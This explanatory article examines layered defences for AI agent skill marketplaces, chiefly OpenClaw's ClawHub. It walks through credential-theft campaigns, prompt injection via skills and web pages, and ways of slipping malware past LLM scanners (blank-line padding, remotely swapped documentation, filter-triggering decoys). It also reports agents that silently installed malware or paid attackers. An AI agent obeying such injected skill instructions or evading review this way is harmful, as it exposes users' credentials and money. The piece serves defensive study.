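# Verified skill marketplaces, sandboxed execution and encrypted credential vaults: how layered defences for AI agents work and where they fail

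## Skills, credentials and the steps of a theft

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. The model receives a request, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one. Many agents accept third-party add-ons called skills, which teach them new tasks. Agents also hold credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, so that they can read a user's mail or write to a user's calendar. A malicious skill can steal these credentials. Developers use three controls against this: checks on which skills an agent may install, sandboxes that confine what a skill runs, and vaults that keep credentials encrypted.

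Much of the public evidence about such thefts concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent by Peter Steinberger that became popular in January 2026. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes it as an agent that runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute shell commands, change files and send network requests. Users mostly give it orders through chat apps.

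### Skills, plugins and the marketplace

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts. At a minimum it is a folder with one file, SKILL.md, which has a name and a description at the top and instructions in ordinary prose below. According to *Skills*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, OpenClaw starts each run by putting a compact list of the available skills into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's request. If a task seems to match a skill, the agent loads the complete SKILL.md and follows it. A skill can cause commands to run even if it contains no code, because the agent has a shell and will try to do what the instructions describe. The documentation accordingly warns users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code".

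A plugin, unlike a skill, is code that runs inside the agent's own process with that process's privileges, so OpenClaw tells its users to treat plugins as trusted code. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a study of OpenClaw and similar agents, lists the malicious plugin as an attack that bypasses the language model. The text of a skill, by contrast, has an effect only if a model or a person acts on it.

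Users and agents get skills from public registries called marketplaces, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, The Hacker News reported. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that publishing a skill took only a SKILL.md file, and that no marketplace tied publications to a verified identity. An attacker's new account therefore looked the same as an honest newcomer's.

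### What an agent holds, and how text can misdirect it

A credential is a secret, such as an API key, a password or an access token, that lets its holder act on a service. The service usually cannot tell the owner from a thief who presents the same secret. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what one agent stores on disk: WhatsApp login data, bot tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, keys for the language models it calls, and tokens for outside tool servers. Some are refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a thief who has one may keep access for a long time. Session transcripts are in the same directory tree and can contain secrets that a user pasted into a chat. Users can store many of these credentials in plain text, and OpenClaw notes that the agent can read those.

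When a skill needs an API key, OpenClaw can place the key in its host process's environment variables for the length of the run. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* describes an attack that steals keys stored this way. The user asks the agent to run a skill's bundled script, which is the natural way to use the skill. The script first collects every environment variable with a name like KEY, TOKEN, PASSWORD or SECRET and sends the values to the attacker's server. It then does its advertised job, so the user sees a working tool.

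Without a sandbox, a program that the agent starts runs with the user's permissions. It can read the agent's own keys, as well as the SSH keys used to log in to remote servers, the browser's saved passwords and the files of a cryptocurrency wallet.

An attacker can also get at these things without supplying any program by using prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The model receives the user's request, a web page and an incoming email as one stream of text, and nothing enforces a boundary between instructions from the user and text from elsewhere. MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page with hidden instructions led OpenClaw to run a script. The script planted further instructions in the agent's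 future system prompts, after which the attacker could send it commands from a remote server. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside a "lethal trifecta". OpenClaw has all three in ordinary use.

A malicious skill can misdirect an agent more easily than a malicious web page can, because the page has to pass off data as instructions, while a skill already consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The attacker only has to make the harmful step look like part of the task. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, lists the usual disguises: credential access is presented as authentication setup, file collection as context synchronisation, and running a command as initialising a helper.

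### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first large theft campaign on ClawHub met almost no controls. Publishing was open, and skills ran with the agent's full privileges unless the user had set up a sandbox. *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the Chinese security company Antiy's response team, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket. A handful followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts began a mass release of 386 skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

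Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) gave the campaign its name. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi Security, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and validated each finding. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used the same method, a fake prerequisite.

A user looking for a YouTube summariser or a wallet tracker found a skill with professional documentation. Antiy CERT puts the documentation at 500 to 700 lines and suspects that a language model wrote it. The attackers claimed under the heading "Prerequisites" that the skill needed a helper program, called openclaw-agent in Koi's example. Windows users got a link to an encrypted ZIP archive on GitHub, along with its password. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing page and directions to copy the command there into Terminal, the Mac's command line. The attackers used a password because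 antivirus scanners cannot look inside an encrypted archive. VirusTotal examined a skill that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, and no antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained directions for fetching code from elsewhere but almost no code itself.

On a Mac, the pasted command first printed the address of a plausible installer, which it never contacted. It then decoded a scrambled string into a second command, which fetched a script from the attackers' server. The script downloaded a program, removed the quarantine label that prompts macOS to check downloaded files, and started it. Koi, VirusTotal and Antiy CERT identify the program as Atomic Stealer, or AMOS, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) calls it a strain of another stealer, NovaStealer. Its sample and Antiy CERT's are the same size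 to the byte, so the disagreement is probably only over the name. Windows users instead got a trojan that records keystrokes.

Trend Micro analysed 39 skills that largely overlap with Koi's list. It found that the malware opened a fake dialogue box to get the user's login password, then requested permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, a permission many OpenClaw users might already have granted. The malware gathered the contents of the Apple keychain (passwords, certificates and private keys), Apple Notes, documents from three common folders, the stored data of 19 browsers and the files of cryptocurrency wallets. It then compressed the data into a ZIP file and uploaded it to the attackers.

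Trend Micro found that the stealer left .env files alone, though agents often keep the keys to their language models there, and could not explain why. OpenSourceMalware, judging from the program's code, lists .env files among the likely targets. Both may be right, since Antiy CERT found that samples differed in the types of file they looked for. Either way, most of what the campaign took was what Mac stealers had been taking for years. *MalSkillBench* similarly concludes that 703 malicious skills collected on ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns, and that most are familiar supply-chain abuse in a new kind of package.

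The six skills outside the main group were more varied. Three required a fake authentication tool, which is the same trick under another name. Two contained a working Polymarket search with a backdoor around line 180, so an ordinary search gave the attacker an interactive command line on the user's machine. The last, rankaj, was presented as a weather tool and did fetch the weather, but it also read the agent's .env file and posted the contents to a public service that records incoming web requests. Of everything Koi found, rankaj comes closest to the theft that vaults and sandboxes for agents are meant to stop.

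The user did not always run the harmful command. In Trend Micro's tests, OpenClaw could visit the installation page and carry out the steps itself, and the outcome depended on the underlying model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent identified the trick and stopped, while with GPT-4o it either installed the fake tool silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Who runs the command matters for sandboxing, because a command that a person pastes into Terminal runs outside the agent and is not subject to limits on the agent's processes.

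### Why the counts differ

Reports on the campaign give several totals, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Date (2026) | Source | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | Skills found in an audit of the 2,857 on ClawHub |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | A second wave of uploads by seven accounts, 31 January to 2 February |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository from twelve accounts, removed ones included |
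| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Koi's findings so far, as the marketplace passed 10,700 skills |

The series does not show growth from 824 to 1,184, because the largest figure is not the latest and the counts cover different things. Antiy CERT examined everything that had ever appeared in the repository, most of which was already gone from the marketplace, while Koi reported what its own scans found. All the totals also count near-copies separately. For example, the account hightower6eu published 28 versions of the same auto-updater under names with random endings. The totals therefore reflect the volume of uploads more than the variety of attacks.

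The proportion of skills that are malicious is even less certain. Koi's figures come to about 12% of the marketplace on 1 February and a little under 8% on 16 February. *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, repeats a figure from Cisco of more than 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the registry, which would mean ClawHub had about 4,000 skills in total. Antiy CERT counted 3,498 after the first removals, so someone may have divided a later count of malicious skills by an earlier total. *SKILLLITE* also cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 98,380 skills from public registries, which examined the skills' behaviour and found 157 to be malicious, less than 0.2%. This share is probably lower because the survey used both a stricter test and a wider pool.

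The number of people who lost credentials is harder to establish. OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads of hightower6eu's skills, and Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages still online on 5 February, with a combined 14,285 downloads. But not every download leads to an infection, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the attackers inflated their numbers. This would not have been difficult, since MITRE describes a demonstration in which researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to push a poisoned skill past 4,000 downloads within an hour.

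ClawHub removed skills, added a reporting button and later introduced automated screening, but in May Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found two new skills with the same kind of false prerequisite. These skills led to a new server and a different stealer.

### Five steps from installation to theft

The cases above share a course that falls into five steps:

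1. The marketplace lists the skill, and a user or an agent installs it.
2. The agent loads the skill's text into the model's context.
3. Something executes: a bundled script, a command that the agent runs, or a program that the user starts.
4. The running code, or the agent itself, reaches a credential.
5. The credential goes out to the attacker, or the agent uses it for the attacker's ends.

MITRE's catalogue divides an attack into more stages, including separate ones for persistence and for evading defences, but five steps are enough to show where each control applies. The rankaj skill went through them in order, but other attacks skip some. A Mac user who pasted the command from a ClawHavoc page did the third step by hand, without the agent needing to load anything. Prompt injection from a web page starts at the second step because there is no skill to admit.

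The fifth step can end in two ways because an attacker does not always need to see the secret. ClawHavoc ended in exfiltration, which means moving secrets or data to a place the attacker controls. In the other ending, the agent uses the secret for the attacker. Unit 42 describes a skill called letssendit whose instructions led agents to pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet as part of a scheme to drive up the price of a token. The operator did not need to copy anyone's wallet key because the agents made the payments themselves. An agent misused this way is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hiding the credential from the agent does not by itself prevent this.

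A marketplace check acts on the first step by keeping out skills that fail a test of their publisher or contents. A sandbox acts on the third by limiting the files, processes and network addresses that running code can reach, and these limits can also block the fourth and fifth. A vault acts on the fourth by keeping credentials encrypted on disk. None of them acts directly on the second step, where the model reads the skill's text as instructions. Using the three together is a form of defence in depth, which means placing several controls in an attacker's path so that an attack does not succeed just because one of them fails.

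## What a marketplace check can establish about a skill

The protection a marketplace check gives depends on what it tests. "Verified" may mean that the marketplace knows the publisher, that someone signed the package, that malware scanners found nothing, that a language model or a person reviewed the contents, or that an organisation put the skill on its approved list. A skill can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

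### Five meanings of "verified"

A marketplace that authenticates publishers can link a skill to an account, which on ClawHub and SkillsDirectory is a GitHub account. Skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, does not authenticate publishers, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which studied 238,180 skills from these three marketplaces and GitHub. An account lets the marketplace trace a publisher's other uploads and remove them together. It does not show who controls the account or what they intend, and attackers sometimes take over an honest developer's account. The attackers behind TrojanPony, a malware campaign that began in July 2026, used a stolen GitHub token to push their code into 20 real developers' repositories, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). A skill's star count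 is a poor substitute for knowing its publisher. The security company AIR tested this by getting its own skill accepted into a repository with about 36,000 stars, and the skill took on the repository's star count, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since the key's holder signed it. This is evidence of the file's origin, but malware can have a valid signature too. According to the security company Snyk, ClawHub did not require signatures in early 2026. A signature may also cover only part of a package. The TrojanPony skills contained a renamed copy of the genuine updater for Notepad++, a Windows text editor. The updater's signature was valid but did not cover libcurl.dll, a code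 library that the updater loaded from its own folder when it started. The attackers had put a malicious version of the library in that folder.

A clean malware scan means that the scanning engines found nothing they recognised. This is good evidence that the package contains no copies of known malware, but weak evidence that it contains no new malware. It also provides little evidence about programs outside the package, which is where ClawHavoc kept its stealer.

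A reviewer, human or language model, reads the skill's instructions and code and judges whether they fit its stated purpose. The reviewer can catch harmful instructions that a malware scanner has no rule for, but the verdict covers only what the reviewer read and understood.

An approved list shows only that someone in the organisation accepted the skill, whether after a careful audit or because a colleague needed it quickly. Unit 42 advises organisations to validate the publisher and audit a package's source files line by line, which is realistic for thirty skills but not for sixty thousand. The advantage of such a list is that, if the organisation's agents can install only what is on it, it blocks new malicious skills by default, including those nobody has recognised as malicious.

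### How three marketplaces screen skills

ClawHub hosts skills itself. A publisher uploads a package, which may contain only certain file types and no binaries or archives, according to Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). Two main scanners then check the package. One is VirusTotal, which combines antivirus engines with a language model. According to VirusTotal (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts and other files, and summarises what the skill does, regardless of its description. It looks for outside code that the skill downloads and runs, access to sensitive data, network activity, and instructions that could push the agent into unsafe behaviour.

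The other is ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, which gives the package to a second language model with a custom prompt. By June 2026 the default model was GPT 5.5. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it classifies as malicious and gives others labels such as "Pass" or "Review". In June it also began working with NVIDIA, whose tool is intended to analyse every skill and document what it does.

Skills.sh adds a skill to its index when a user installs it through the Skills.sh command-line tool with usage reporting switched on. The developer only has to put the skill on GitHub, and the tool downloads the files directly from there. Three outside scanners (Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket) analyse the skills, and the site shows their results. A listing therefore shows that somebody once installed the skill, and the scans are the only check.

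SkillsDirectory has publishers log in through GitHub, moderates their submissions and applies more than 50 detection rules. Its command-line tool downloads the skill files from GitHub. On marketplaces that deliver files this way, a skill's contents can change after the scan. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports a campaign on Skills.sh that changed cloned skills after they were scanned.

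### Why skills are hard to scan

Scanners work best when harmful files contain something that harmless files do not. But many legitimate skills also tell the agent to install a helper program, read an API key or send data to a web address. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that code which reads environment variables may be doing ordinary configuration or covertly stealing data. Telling the two apart depends on where the data goes and whether the user would expect that, which is hard to write as a pattern.

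*MalSkillBench* classifies attacks by where the harmful part is. In code injection, the harmful part is in a script or a block of code. One skill appeared to be a calculator, but its script connected to the attacker's server and gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. The code was almost identical to code in a malicious Python package, so a scanner made for such packages has a fair chance of finding it.

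In prompt injection, the scripts are harmless and the attack is in the instructions. The entire skill may be a pretext, or the attack may be one to three sentences in an otherwise legitimate document. Attackers can also hide text from human readers in HTML comments, invisible characters or look-alike letters. In a mixed attack, the instructions tell the agent to download or prepare a file that a script later uses to do the damage, and neither the instructions nor the script has to look malicious by itself.

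Some written instructions do harm without leading to an intrusion. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a ClawHub skill that compared banks, brokerages and crypto exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time it ran, the skill had the agent first fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time and profit from what looked like expert advice. A malware engine has nothing to match in such a skill, so a reviewer has to decide whether it is fraud or just aggressive marketing.

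### What a flag is worth

By March 2026, marketplace scanners had flagged 46.8% of the 18,412 skills listed on ClawHub, 23% of the 86,800 on Skills.sh and 6% of the 36,109 on SkillsDirectory. Holzbauer and colleagues compared the scanning tools used by ClawHub and Skills.sh, along with Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and an analysis with the language model GPT-5.3.

| Tool | Skills flagged on ClawHub | Skills flagged on Skills.sh |
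|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% | not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The Cisco scanner flagged similar shares of skills on ClawHub and Skills.sh, so much of the gap between the two marketplaces probably comes from the choice of scanner. The tools also flagged different skills. Of the 27,111 skills scanned by all five tools that covered Skills.sh, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one tool each, and 33 were flagged by all five.

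This does not prove that most flags are wrong, since scanners that look for different things would also give different results. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious beside the rest of their GitHub projects. A script that reads cloud passwords, for example, is less alarming in a project that manages cloud servers. They randomly sampled 3,000 pairs of skill and repository from the skills that both the Cisco scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as risky, and copied the repository for 2,887 of them. A language model then compared each skill with the project's README file and up to three other files.

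Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. Two researchers checked 20 of the flagged repositories by hand. Two of the repositories had gone offline, and the researchers judged the other 18 benign.

The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills, and it may be too low. The sample left out ClawHub, where most of the documented thefts began, because skills there have no GitHub project to compare them with. The method also relies on material that an attacker can write. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build a repository with convincing documentation and hide the malicious part elsewhere. The TrojanPony attackers got a convincing project more easily, by copying a popular one.

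Liu and colleagues tested what skills do when they run. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index GitHub repositories without vetting them. They searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and used a language model to look for manipulative instructions in the text, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake API and SSH keys as bait, and recorded its network connections, file access and system calls. Of these candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Two of the researchers reviewed all 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries removed all 157. A single actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

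The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before acting would have looked clean. The collection also predates the mass uploads to ClawHub. Even so, fewer than 4% of the candidates were malicious, which is consistent with the repository study's finding that most alarms are false.

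Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they count different things. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports a critical security issue in 534 of 3,984 skills (13.4%). According to *MalSkillBench*, Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads in the same set (about 2%).

### Why most alarms are false

A good scanner can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious skills and 495 harmless ones, so 84% of its 590 flags are false. Five malicious skills pass, along with 9,405 harmless ones.

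The scanner is still useful. A user who picks a skill at random from those that passed has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting a malicious one, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. But if the marketplace blocks every flagged skill, it turns away 495 legitimate ones, and if it only shows a warning, users will learn that warnings are usually wrong. The share of false flags rises as malicious skills get rarer. With 16 malicious skills in 10,000, about the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 97% of the flags would be false.

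The example also assumes that attackers submit a skill once and accept the result. In practice, they can change it and try again. hightower6eu published 28 versions of one auto-updater. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker with that many would have about a 76% chance of getting at least one through. Near-copies tend to pass or fail together, so the attacker would need versions that really differ. Those now take little effort to make. *MalSkillBench* reports producing more than 3,000 malicious skills with a self-hosted language model.

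### How detectors perform on known attacks

*MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills. Most were written by a version of the Qwen3.5-35B model with its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. Given real attack patterns and honest skills to use as camouflage, the model wrote 3,757 candidates covering 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and hiding place. An agent then ran each candidate in a monitored container. A candidate was kept only if system records showed the expected behaviour or a second language model judged, with at least 70% confidence, that it had occurred, and 3,214 passed. The researchers added 703 skills published by real attackers and 27 from the test suites of existing tools. For comparison, they used 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub as harmless examples.

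The test covered nine tools made for skills, some in more than one configuration. The best caught 98.4% of the code-injection attacks but did far worse on prompt injection and on attacks that try to control the agent. No tool scored above 88.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

The choice of test set can change how scanners rank. VirusTotal was near the bottom on the full benchmark but at the top on the subset of 703 skills from real attackers, where the share it caught was 66 percentage points higher. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703 skills, so a tool that recognises one large campaign does very well on them. A marketplace that chose a scanner for its record against past campaigns would be well protected if those campaigns returned, but might not notice how little else the scanner catches.

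The study also tested tools designed to check only the code or only the instructions, such as scanners for ordinary software packages and defences against prompt injection. Some caught many attacks, but only by flagging almost everything, including 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills in one case. Combining the two kinds of tool did not solve this, because neither examines how the instructions and the code work together.

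The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate is probably too low. A prompt-injection skill counted as verified even if the agent recognised the attack and refused to follow it. Some of the attacks that detectors missed would therefore not have worked on that agent.

### Skills that passed the screening

An attacker doesn't need to disguise a harmful instruction that the scanner never reads. Trail of Bits got a test skill past both of ClawHub's scanners on the first attempt by putting 100,000 blank lines between harmless text and openly malicious code. ClawHub's own scanner cut the file off before the malicious code, and VirusTotal's model also missed it. A person viewing the skill on the website could miss it too, unless they noticed how far the page scrolled.

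A real attacker put the padding last. Unit 42 found that the README file of a skill called omnicogg began with a command that installed the AMOS stealer, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip files above a certain size. The security company JFrog had disclosed the skill in March 2026, but in mid-May users could still download it, and VirusTotal rated it clean.

The two skills with false prerequisites that Unit 42 found in May used no such trick. They were presented as assistants for the trading site TradingView, and ClawHub's automated audit gave one a "Pass" and the other no verdict, although ClawHavoc had already made false prerequisites well known. ClawHub deleted all five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned the accounts.

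VirusTotal returned to the problem of hidden text in October with *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), after an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. People miss text hidden in places such as HTML comments and invisible characters because a web page does not display it, but an agent that loads the raw file receives all of it. A scanner that reads the raw file can at least find such text, so this is a weakness of human review more than of automated review.

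Language-model reviewers have their own weakness because they must read text that the attacker wrote. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) describes a malicious script containing a fake request about nuclear weapons, apparently meant to trigger the safety filters of an AI system analysing the script. The script was not a skill, but a skill's author could try the same thing on a marketplace's reviewer.

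The harmful part can also be outside the package. AIR's test skill told the agent to install a software kit by following documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. The skill itself contained no malicious setup instructions, and it passed the scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into the major registries, which examine the package they receive. It reportedly reached 26,000 agents.

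### Skills that are harmful only in combination

Marketplaces scan one package at a time, but an agent may use several skills in one task. For example, one skill might save a diagnostic log that includes the agent's environment variables, and another might post logs to a public support forum. Both would work as described, but an agent that used them together to get help with an error could publish the user's API keys.

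This could happen by accident, but an attacker could also plan it. *MalSkillBench* includes mixed attacks that split the harmful steps between a skill's instructions and its script. An attacker could instead split them between two skills published from different accounts.

A marketplace cannot realistically test every combination of skills. *MalSkillBench* reports more than 64,000 skills on ClawHub, which makes over two billion possible pairs. Someone with 20 installed skills has only 190 pairs, so checking combinations on the user's own machine is far more practical. The marketplace also does not know what else the user has installed or which credentials the agent holds.

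### Installs that bypass the marketplace

A skill is a folder, so a user or an agent can install one from anywhere. The TrojanPony malware campaign took advantage of this. AIR Security published the original report, *TrojanPony: A Live Skills Malware Campaign*, on 26 November 2026. The attackers copied popular add-ons for coding agents such as Claude Code, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, and offered the copies on GitHub as improved versions. The copies kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the findings, *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026).

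The copy called ponytail-improved started the Notepad++ updater during installation, and a plugin version ran it hidden and with elevated privileges. After the updater loaded the attackers' library, the malware set Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore certain locations. It then installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which survived a restart and could download further tools for stealing credentials.

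The attackers' original account had disappeared by the time of the report, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories with the malicious code. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies under other accounts that stay online when the original is gone. Another 51 involved a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonged to developers whose projects the attackers had hijacked, and three contained fake AI desktop apps. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and AIR suspected the attackers had inflated the number.

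A marketplace check would not necessarily have helped. On 26 November one of the malicious skills was also on Skills.sh, where it had passed all three security audits. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal.

Researchers at the security company Island found a larger operation, which they call FakeGit, with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 of these posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common protocol. They appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues, so people could also find them through listings that looked legitimate. In a version of the attack that Island calls AgentBaiting, an agent finds the malicious repository on its own while looking for a new capability, so it can pick the skill without a person seeing any warning beside it.

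A marketplace can remove its own listings, but it has no control over a skill folder that an agent copies from GitHub. An organisation's approved list can cover these installs if the organisation enforces it on the machine where the agent runs. If the list is only a policy for employees to follow, an agent with a shell can still download skills that aren't on it.

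## Whether the skill that runs is the skill that was checked

A marketplace check covers only the files that the scanner received. The agent runs the skill later, when the files may have changed. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The term comes from operating systems, where a program might confirm that a user may open a file and then open it a fraction of a second later, after an attacker has swapped it. With skills the gap can last for weeks, which gives an attacker much more time to change the files.

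A skill's files can change between the scan and the installation, or later through an automatic update. Even if the files stay the same, the skill can send the agent to a web page that its owner can rewrite at any time.

### Hashes, pins and signatures

The usual way to detect a changed file is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string starting with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one starting with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one, and guessing would take around 2^256 attempts. An installer can therefore treat two files with the same hash as identical.

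Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, uses a hash to identify each saved state of a project, called a commit. The hash normally has 40 characters and depends on every file in the project and on the commits before it.

Pinning means telling an installer to accept only one version. A pin to a branch, such as "main", guarantees very little, because the owner can put new files on the branch at any time. A version number is better, but the registry still has to make sure that it always refers to the same files. A hash is computed from the files' contents, so it is the strongest pin, provided that the installer checks it.

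A signature shows who vouched for a file, but it doesn't by itself prove that the file is the version that was reviewed. A publisher whose first version passed review can sign a malicious update with the same key. A signature from the reviewer helps more. A marketplace could sign a statement that it had reviewed the package with a certain hash, and the installer could then check that the statement is genuine and that the package matches the hash.

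### How an installer should check a package

A sound check takes six steps:

1. The marketplace downloads the package once, computes its hash and reviews that copy.
2. It records the hash next to the verdict, in a place that the skill's publisher cannot edit.
3. When a user installs the skill, the installer downloads the package to a temporary folder and runs nothing in it.
4. The installer computes the hash of the files that arrived.
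5. It compares the result with the recorded hash, and if they differ, it deletes the files and stops.
6. If they match, the agent loads that same copy, without downloading it again.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. An installer that takes the hash from the download server, or assumes that it received the version it requested, has not verified the skill. Because a skill is a folder, the hash must also cover the list of files, or an attacker could add a new file without changing the existing ones. Another program on the user's machine could still change the skill after installation, so it is safer for the agent to recompute the hash each time it loads the skill.

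A matching hash shows only that the contents are the ones the marketplace reviewed. If the scanner missed something, the installer will still install it. A hash also doesn't show where the contents came from. *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers who exploited this kind of trust in hashes on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, to disguise malicious commits.

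### Skills that fetch content when they run

A hash of the package can't cover what the agent fetches later. In *Technical Report* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, a company that sells security scanners, found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub fetch and process untrusted third-party content, such as web pages or forum posts. They also found that 2.9% download code or instructions that the agent acts on and that nobody can verify in advance. Among the skills they had confirmed as malicious, 54% fetch untrusted content and 21% have these unverifiable dependencies.

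The two groups need different treatment. A skill that summarises the news has to fetch pages, and one of them may contain a prompt injection. For a skill in the smaller group, whoever runs the remote server controls part of what the skill does.

That server's owner may be honest. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a skill that checks Moltbook's website every few hours for a newer version and, if there is one, downloads the new instructions over the old ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that Moltbook's operator, or presumably anyone who broke into its server, could use this to send malicious instructions to the whole user base, which they put at 1.5 million.

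AIR's test skill, which passed every scanner, used a less obvious version of the same technique. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Johannes Hoppe (2026) read the file, which was still on GitHub in September. It contained instructions for the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as "the ground truth" and to handle the installation without bothering the user with technicalities. The documentation link went to AIR's own site, stitch-design.ai, instead of Google's, but the advice would otherwise be sensible for a new and fast-changing tool.

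At first the link led to the real documentation, so a scanner or a person who followed it would have found nothing wrong. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers, waited for installations, and then replaced the page. The new page contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script. According to The Hacker News (2026), the script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which is how the firm counted about 26,000 agents. That count deserves some suspicion, because nobody outside AIR has confirmed it and AIR used the same report to promote a skill marketplace it was about to launch. But the method doesn't depend on the count, and anyone can still inspect the skill file.

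Neither a hash check nor a second scan of the package would have stopped this attack, because the package never changed. A scanner that regularly revisited the link might have detected the new page, unless the server showed scanners one page and agents another. The reliable remedy was to include the setup instructions in the package and pin the software kit by its hash. AIR would then have had to submit its malicious instructions for review.

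### Clean copies that turned malicious

In the next case, the package itself changed. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign against users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools. On 2 July 2026, an attacker with the GitHub account karli-paperclip copied the whole Paperclip project, including several useful skills, into a new organisation called getpaperclipai, a name easily mistaken for the real one. By 5 July, Skills.sh was showing installs of the copied skills, whose files were still identical to the originals.

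On 11 July the attacker added a file called setup-installation.md in seven places. The file contained instructions for the agent to download a block of encoded text from a web address, decode it, run the result and delete it. The decoded program searched up to 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, .env files and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the attacker. That day, the leading skill in the family was eighth on the marketplace's trending list.

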